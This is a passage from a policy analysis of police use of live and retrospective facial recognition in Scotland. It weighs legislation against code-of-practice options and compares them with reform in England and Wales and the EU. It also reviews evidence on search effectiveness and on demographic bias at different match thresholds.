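Plastow ranked the legal options in his March letter to MSPs (Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, *Criminal Justice Committee*, 2026). He called an Act the "gold standard", LFR provisions in his Code of Practice "silver", and the approach in England and Wales, which relies on the common law and force policies, "bronze".

| Option | Who approves it | Parliament's role | How secure it is in court |
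|---|---|---|---|
| Act of the Scottish Parliament (gold) | The Scottish Parliament | Members debate, amend and vote on a bill | Strongest basis, but a court can strike down an Act that breaches Convention rights |
| LFR provisions in the Code of Practice (silver) | Scottish ministers, who bring the Code into effect by regulations | The Criminal Justice Committee examines it, but no full vote is required | Untested, but probably at least as secure as a police policy with the same rules |
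| Common law and police policies (bronze) | The police | No vote or debate required | Depends on the policy: South Wales Police lost in 2020 and the Metropolitan Police won in 2026 |

The silver option relies on section 7(4) of the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020, which allows the Code to make different provision for different purposes. Plastow could therefore write specific rules for LFR without changing the Act. The rules would bind officers, and he could enforce them like the rest of the Code.

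The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner is already revising the Code, but apparently not to add detailed provisions on LFR. In June his *Outcomes Report* (2026) described the amendments as "minor but important", with a revised Code expected in late 2026 or early 2027. The consultation closed on 4 September, according to his *Newsletter No.14* (2026). Detailed LFR provisions would probably need another revision.

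Duplication is also a risk. The SPA expects Police Scotland to write its own LFR code, and Plastow warned that officers might not know which code to follow. He would prefer binding rules in one place. A police document could still be useful for practical instructions, provided it did not set a different legal standard.

Plastow's account of the bronze option is partly wrong. He told the committee that the surveillance camera code in England and Wales is non-statutory, is voluntary for councils and private operators, and does not cater for police use of LFR. But section 29 of the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 requires the Home Secretary to prepare the code, and section 33 requires police chiefs and councils to have regard to it. The code is voluntary only for operators outside the Act's list of public authorities. Webster told O'Sullivan that the code does cover LFR and had "proven to be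 a platform for LFR use".

Plastow is right that the camera code is weak. Breaking it does not in itself make a police force liable in court, and Webster cannot enforce it as Plastow can enforce his own Code. But Plastow overstated the problem when he said that England and Wales have no independent oversight of LFR beyond data protection. The Home Office's *Options assessment* lists several bodies that help oversee facial recognition and similar technologies, including the police inspectorate, and calls the arrangement a "patchwork" that is hard to understand.

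Scotland would also start from a better position than bronze, because the existing Code already covers images of faces. Even if ministers did nothing, Police Scotland would have to follow both the Code and its own LFR policy. But no one outside the police would have set binding rules on watchlists and locations.

### Why ask for an Act?

In *Commissioner welcomes High Court ruling on Live Facial Recognition in London*, Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Plastow welcomed the decision and noted the court's finding that the Metropolitan Police's policy had appropriate legal safeguards. He also welcomed Home Office investment in live facial recognition for every force in England and Wales, and called for similar funding in Scotland after the May election.

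The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner took a different position in his letter to Gray of 25 May, *Live Facial Recognition (LFR) in UK Policing* (2026). He wrote that England and Wales had introduced LFR in a "legal vacuum", and complained that the Home Secretary had "put the cart before the horse" by funding the rollout before proposing legislation. Yet only weeks earlier he had welcomed that funding and asked Scottish ministers for the same, without making an Act a condition.

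The phrase "legal vacuum" is also hard to reconcile with the judgment, because the High Court had just found that existing law, together with a detailed policy, met the Convention's requirement of a basis in law. He may have meant only that no Act deals specifically with LFR, which is true.

The letter makes two main arguments for an Act. The first is that it would give Police Scotland legal certainty that opponents "cannot easily" challenge in court. An Act could settle any argument over whether the police have the power to use LFR, but it would not end litigation. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court ruled against part of the Scottish Parliament's "named person" scheme for children because its rules on sharing information were not "in accordance with the law" under Article 8. An LFR Act with vague limits could fail for the same reason. Opponents could also challenge individual deployments as disproportionate.

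The other argument, about democratic legitimacy, is stronger, and the High Court's ruling does not affect it. Judges can decide whether a policy is clear enough, but not whether the public should accept LFR. A police force can also rewrite its own policy, so if Police Scotland began with missing people and terrorism suspects, it could later add minor offences without a vote in Parliament. An Act could require the force to get Parliament's permission first. This is the best reason for Plastow's view that elected members should set the terms for using LFR.

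Plastow has not called for an Act on retrospective facial search, which Police Scotland carried out under the existing Code. Treating the two differently is mostly justified, because only LFR processes the face of everyone who walks past. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which he cited to the committee, the European Court of Human Rights said that facial recognition needs detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially when it is used live.

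Retrospective searches can also threaten the right to protest, so an Act that covered only live systems would address only part of the problem. The Russian authorities appear to have used facial recognition first to identify Nikolay Glukhin from images of his protest posted online, and then to find him on the Moscow underground.

### The ministers' answer

Plastow had asked whether an Act might form part of the Scottish Government's programme for 2026 to 2031. FutureScot reported that, after the letter, the government still held that deployment was an operational matter under existing law. At the end of September, more than three months after Gray's reply, Plastow was still asking ministers to introduce legislation, according to O'Sullivan.

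Ministers have a reasonable legal case that LFR does not need its own law. Neither Bridges nor the 2026 ruling requires a dedicated Act, and Scotland's Code is easier to enforce than the camera code in England and Wales. But the general Code would not be enough by itself. Police Scotland would also need a policy at least as specific as the Metropolitan Police's, and would have to show that its use of LFR was necessary. Computer Weekly reported that the government aims to settle whether LFR is lawful before any deployment. If it does, Scotland would at least avoid repeating the experience of South Wales Police.

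Webster considers the Code "a poor substitute for primary legislation", and told O'Sullivan that it was "still to be determined" whether LFR would fall under it. This doubt seems overstated, because the Code covers facial images, and Scottish ministers and Plastow both say that it would apply. Webster's comparison with primary legislation is more convincing, because a revised Code could contain the same limits as an Act, but Parliament would have much less say in choosing them.

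### Reform in England and Wales

The UK Government is legislating for live facial recognition, which its police forces already use. The Home Office consulted from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026, and the King's Speech in May confirmed that the government would introduce a law. Liberty, which had joined the call for Police Scotland to abandon its plans, welcomed the commitment. It said it had long wanted a dedicated framework, but that safeguards should have been in place before the cameras were used.

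The government's response on 4 November, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), proposed specific powers and duties for bodies authorised to use facial recognition and similar technologies. A new independent oversight body would take over and expand the work of existing regulators. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) added that in extreme cases the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. The plan also includes independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and a new statutory code for the police.

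This would be stricter than the present system, but it is not yet clear by how much. The Home Office said police could use LFR only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". In a busy city centre, that would almost always be true. The final law would need a tighter test to restrict use much more than the Metropolitan Police's policy already does.

Webster raised a similar concern on 17 November. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026), he supported the plan but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, whether the new body would have enough resources, and which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code. The government intends to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet laid before Parliament at that point.

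Plastow has asked Scottish ministers to "mirror" these proposals. They go further than his own request in one respect, by covering other biometric technologies as well as LFR. But copying them would mean accepting tests that the UK Government has yet to define. How much an Act would protect people depends on its contents, and Plastow has not published a draft or said exactly which uses he would allow.

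### The EU's limits

The EU AI Act is a more restrictive model. It does not apply in the UK. In the EU it prohibits police from using LFR in public spaces except where strictly necessary for a limited set of purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking
- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life or safety
- locating suspects in listed serious crimes.

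A judge or independent authority must normally approve the use in advance. By contrast, senior officers authorise deployments under the Metropolitan Police's policy.

A member state that wants to use LFR also needs its own legislation. Webster cited a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency on this point when he warned that Scotland could become one of the few countries in Europe without primary legislation. Plastow told the committee that no country had passed a comprehensive Act only on police use of LFR. Both statements can be true, since a country can regulate LFR in a wider law.

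Plastow treats the EU as evidence of a trend towards primary legislation, but he does not appear to have said whether Scotland should adopt the same limits. Those limits would restrict some of the uses he wants, including his main example, finding registered sex offenders who may be breaching court orders. An offender under a court order is not necessarily a suspect in a serious crime or an imminent threat, so a general search for such people in a crowd would be hard to fit within the EU exceptions. Members drafting a Scottish Act would have to decide whether to permit such searches.

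### UK police bodies and the Commissioner's remit

An Act or revised Code that applied only to Police Scotland would leave out the British Transport Police, the National Crime Agency and UK border officers, who also work in Scotland. The 2020 Act does not cover them either. Plastow says LFR is already available to UK policing bodies that operate in Scotland. If one of them used it at a Scottish railway station, a passenger could complain to the Information Commissioner about the handling of their data but could not use Plastow's complaints procedure.

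The planned UK law might close part of this gap. Digital Policy Alert's *Home Office opened consultation on legal framework for law enforcement use* notes that the 2025 proposal covered England and Wales and, across the UK, reserved matters such as immigration, on which only Westminster can legislate. It is not yet clear how far the resulting bill would govern LFR on Scotland's railways.

In September Plastow complained that Scottish Government officials had made "no tangible progress" on bringing UK bodies under his oversight. The government responded on 27 November in its first five-year review of his functions. O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *Extending biometrics oversight to prisons in Scotland would strengthen security, says Commissioner* that ministers will seek the UK Government's consent to extend his oversight to bodies such as the National Crime Agency and the British Transport Police.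 They have not yet obtained that consent.

Ministers also plan a scoping exercise on regulations to bring prisons within Plastow's remit. Scottish prisons hold more than 8,000 people and take their fingerprints and photographs without the kind of independent oversight he provides for policing. The Home Office plans to use LFR in prisons in England and Wales, including where prisoners leave custody. Plastow welcomed the review and said that biometric data could help prevent mistaken releases and escapes, but needed special protection because it is so sensitive.

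The government will consider further whether to add other criminal justice bodies and public space camera partnerships to Plastow's remit. He has described the expansion as low-cost, but given his warning about complaints, ministers would need to reconsider his staffing before giving him several more organisations to oversee. A wider remit would also not settle what the rules on LFR should be, because he would apply the same general principles to more bodies unless Parliament passes an Act or he revises the Code.

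## What the evidence shows about effectiveness and bias

Police Scotland has no results of its own from live facial recognition (LFR). The closest Scottish evidence comes from retrospective facial search, which the force used for years without recording how well it worked. For LFR, the main evidence is the Metropolitan Police's arrest figures and laboratory tests of the software.

### Retrospective search in Scotland

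The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) covers searches from April 2023 to March 2024. The Commissioner and the inspectorate of constabulary examined the Police National Database (PND) and the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), a UK collection of illegal images and videos that police use to identify victims and offenders.

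| Database | Searches | Successes found | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PND | 3,813 | 57 matches or leads | 1.5% |
| CAID | 193 | 24 matches confirmed by staff | 12.4% |
| Both | 4,006 | 81 | 2.0% |

This is the source of Plastow's figure that about 98% of searches fail. He later dated it to 2024/25, but the data are from the year before. The reviewers also wrote that these searches did not produce "any potential matches", but the numbers probably don't measure that. They appear to count results that staff accepted as a match or a lead, whereas the software can also suggest faces that an investigator then rejects. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* cites police documents showing that 56% of PND searches produced potential matches before a change of settings in 2024.

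The true number of successes may be higher than 57. Police Scotland did not track the results of its searches, so the reviewers could count only the matches they found evidence of.

In his March 2026 letter, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner said the rate was low mainly because most of the people in the probe images had no custody photograph from an earlier arrest, so the software could not have found them. Poor images from crime scenes and custody suites also contributed.

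The software performed far better in the NPL's test. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), it returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, when that person was in the gallery. Both figures can be correct, because most of Police Scotland's searches may have been for people who were not in the gallery it searched.

However, people missing from the PND probably do not explain the whole gap. If the software worked as well in Scotland as in the test, then fewer than 2% of the people Police Scotland looked for had a usable photograph on the PND. That seems low, since police often arrest the same people more than once. The software may also have missed people because real probe images were worse than the test photographs, and some successes may not have been recorded.

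Faulty custody photographs also left PND users unable to search a sizeable portion of Police Scotland's images. Between 2019 and 2024, a software problem caused some images to be saved below the recommended file size, and compression reduced their quality further. The new custody cameras should improve future photographs but will not repair old ones, and the reviewers warned that trying to restore the old photographs could make them unreliable. The same weakness could affect LFR, because a Scottish watchlist would probably use custody photographs too.

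The reviewers concluded that retrospective search was lawful and ethical but of "limited overall effectiveness". The match rate only partly supports the finding on effectiveness, because one lead in a serious case could justify many failed searches. Staff also said CAID could cut the time needed to review 10,000 images from up to three days to about an hour. But Police Scotland could not show how many leads had ended in an arrest or a solved case, or how often the software had been wrong.

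It is also unclear whether other forces did better. The Metropolitan Police ran about five times as many PND searches per head of population, but the review compares only the number of searches, not their results.

The reviewers recommended that Police Scotland:

- write a specific policy on retrospective search, including prohibited uses, accuracy, oversight and complaints
- improve its custody images before joining the Home Office's new facial matching service
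- assess training needs and make sure staff know the relevant law and the Code of Practice
- collect data on how well the searches work, then decide what it can safely publish.

Use of the system was growing. Police Scotland disclosed 8,311 PND facial searches between July 2023 and March 2025, or almost 400 a month, compared with about 320 a month in the year the review covered.

### Bias in the Police National Database software

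The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the Home Office published in December 2025, describes a test of the PND software using photographs of 401 volunteers. The gallery held about 180,000 images, compared with about 19 million on the PND. In 3,513 searches the person was in the gallery, and the NPL measured how often the software found them. In another 3,914 the person was absent, so any match was a false positive.

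The results depended on the match threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the right people but also returns more of the wrong ones.

| Threshold | Right person returned | False positives: all | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
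| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was also higher for women than for men, and for people under 42 than for those 42 and over. These differences were statistically significant, meaning chance is unlikely to explain them.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but created a different inequality. The software then missed about 13% of the Black people it should have found, 9% of the white people and 2% of the Asian people.

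False positives mainly put people in the gallery at risk, because an investigator may treat them as possible suspects. The NPL estimated which people would be falsely matched if the probe images had the same demographic mix as arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked false matches, although they accounted for about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation.

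The test did not measure how well officers catch these mistakes. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND facial searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but the number of people questioned after a wrong match is unknown.

### The choice of threshold

The Home Office would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use, but its summary suggests that it may be 0.80 or lower. In the test, the software found the right person about 99% of the time or more only at those thresholds, where the differences between groups were large. The Home Office's description of the bias as occurring in "a limited set of circumstances" is too reassuring if those circumstances include normal police use.

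Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, ordered a higher threshold but reversed the decision the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches producing potential matches had fallen from 56% to 14%.

Some of the matches lost in that fall were probably false, and others may have been correct but scored poorly because the images were bad. The reported figures do not separate the two, so they do not show that the police lost three quarters of their useful results. Nor can they show how much effectiveness forces would have given up for fairer results.

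The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) did not hear about the bias until late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police (ICO, 2025, *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*). In August 2026 the ICO called on police forces to follow its recommendations on facial recognition (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

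Some of the bias may have been avoidable. The PND used a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, and the company had since released several updates, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

### Suspension and the replacement software

Police Scotland suspended PND facial search as soon as the test results came out. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner told the Criminal Justice Committee that no other UK force had done so. Police Scotland planned to adopt the Home Office's replacement, which uses Idemia software, early in a UK-wide rollout starting in 2026/27.

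Searching does not appear to have resumed. The Scottish Police Authority's *Police Scotland and SPA Forensic Services Joint Biometric Strategy* (2026), which went to a committee on 6 August, states that Police Scotland was still seeking the governance and approvals it needed to use the new search portal. No public announcement of a return to searching had appeared by early December.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the new software on the same set of images. At thresholds from 3052 to 3981 (Idemia uses a different scale from Cognitec), the software found everyone who was in the gallery and returned no false positives, so the results did not differ between groups.

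Outside that range, some differences returned. At a threshold of 2010, people under 42 had more false positives than older people. At a threshold of 7727, the software found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people.

Plastow told the committee that the study confirmed no statistically significant bias, but this is true only at suitable settings. The study's photographs were also mostly of good quality, and the NPL notes that police may need to adjust the threshold for images of different quality. Before resuming searches, Police Scotland should find out which setting the new service will use and who can change it. Otherwise, forces could again ask for a lower threshold if a fair one gave them fewer leads.

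### Were the searches ethical?

The NPL's findings weaken the 2025 verdict that Police Scotland's searches were ethical. The reviewers had some grounds for that verdict, since a person checked every possible match, operators were told to ignore the similarity scores and use their own judgement, and staff showed a good understanding of human rights. These safeguards make a wrongful arrest less likely, but they do not stop the software from putting innocent Black women on lists of possible suspects more often than innocent white women.

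Doubts were already justified in March 2025, when the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and the inspectorate could not obtain information about any steps Police Scotland had taken to check the software for bias. They cited 2019 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which false positive rates for some facial recognition software varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They also wrote that nobody could assess the fairness of PND searches without better data. On that evidence, they could reasonably have called the staff's conduct ethical, but not the system as a whole.

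The lack of checks also raises a question about the verdict of "lawful", because South Wales Police lost the Bridges case partly for failing to take reasonable steps to check its software for bias. Police chiefs knew about the PND problem six months before Plastow published the review, but it is unclear whether he or Police Scotland knew.

Plastow called the suspension "compelling evidence" of the force's ethical stance. Police Scotland deserves credit for stopping when other forces continued, but it stopped because of a test that the Home Office had commissioned. The reviewers found no sign that the force had checked the software itself in the years it had been using it.

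### Arrests in London

Plastow's LFR figures come from the Metropolitan Police. He gave none for South Wales Police, so his figures cannot show whether a smaller force gets similar results.

In his June 2025 blog, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner cited 578 arrests during LFR deployments in London in 2024. These were about 0.6% of the force's 96,423 arrests and equivalent to 0.06% of recorded crime. The comparison with recorded crime makes LFR look less effective than it is, because all the force's arrests together were equivalent to only about 10% of recorded crime.

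LFR's share of arrests is also low partly because the force used it only about twice a week. Each deployment led to five or six arrests on average. Whether that is a good use of officers' time depends on how many took part and what they would otherwise have been doing, which Plastow's figures do not cover.

The 2024 total included 55 people the blog describes as rapists and sexual offenders, 9.5% of those arrested. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner later cited 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, of which more than a quarter were of sex offenders and people involved in violence against women and girls. These figures support his argument that LFR can help protect women and children. However, the police decide who goes on the watchlist, so the proportions partly reflect whom they chose to look for.

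In the same letter, Plastow wrote that the Metropolitan Police had scanned 1.9 million faces to make 1,000 arrests. That is one arrest for every 1,900 faces scanned. This ratio measures how many people LFR affects for each arrest, but not how many it wrongly identifies.

### False alerts and bias in live systems

Neither the blog nor the letter gives the number of false alerts. Police forces can report false alerts as a share of faces scanned or as a share of all alerts, and the two rates can be very different. Suppose the cameras scan 100,000 faces and produce 20 alerts, of which five are wrong. False alerts are then 0.005% of faces scanned but 25% of all alerts.

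The rate per face is useful to a passer-by who wants to know their risk of a mistaken alert. It will usually look tiny because almost no one who walks past is on the watchlist. An officer deciding how far to trust the system will find the rate per alert more useful, but that rate also depends on how many people on the watchlist pass. If none do, every alert will be false, however good the software is.

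The risk of a false match also depends on the size of the watchlist. In 2023 the NPL tested NeoFace, the LFR software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Computer Weekly reported that, at a threshold of 0.6, the software falsely matched one person in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 images, but only one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. A shorter watchlist therefore reduces false matches as well as limiting whom the police look for. The Metropolitan Police's watchlists contain at least 10,000 names.

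As with the PND software, the threshold affected bias. The NPL found no statistically significant difference between groups at 0.6. ID Tech Wire reported that Black people were significantly more likely to be falsely matched at 0.58 and below, and that there were no false positives at 0.64. Plastow was therefore right to say that the Metropolitan Police's software was free of significant bias when "set appropriately", but a Scottish Act or Code would need to ensure that it stayed that way.

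The test may also have been too small to detect every difference between groups. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports only eight false positives at thresholds from 0.60 to 0.62, so few that a real difference might not be statistically significant. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told MPs that the test was "a snapshot of a single version of a single system".

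Police Scotland would need test results for whichever product it chose. The NPL has since tested another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63, but does not give the result for 50, the lowest of the three thresholds considered.

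Even unbiased software could affect some communities more than others. If the police used LFR more often in areas with many Black residents, those residents would face more scans and probably more false alerts. A laboratory test cannot detect this, so Police Scotland would also have to monitor where it used the cameras and whom officers stopped.

### What would show that LFR is necessary

Arrest figures show that LFR can find wanted people, but not how much crime it prevents. Officers might have found some of those people anyway, and some arrests will not lead to a charge. LFR might also prevent harm without an arrest, for example by finding a missing child.

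To show that LFR is necessary, the police would have to compare it with less intrusive methods. They could use LFR to look for one group of wanted people and spend the same number of officer hours looking for a similar group through home visits, intelligence and ordinary patrols. Evaluators could then compare how many people each method found, how serious the suspected offences were, and how many people officers stopped by mistake.

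The obvious way to test LFR for monitoring registered sex offenders is to compare it with unannounced visits by the officers who manage them. If LFR regularly found breaches of court orders that those visits missed, Plastow's main argument would be much stronger. Testing whether LFR reduces crime would require comparing similar areas with and without it. Evaluators would also need to check neighbouring areas, in case offenders had moved there.

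The London figures Plastow cites do not include any of these comparisons. A Scottish pilot could provide them if independent evaluators ran the study and Police Scotland recorded the result of every alert from the first day. It did not record results this way for its retrospective searches.
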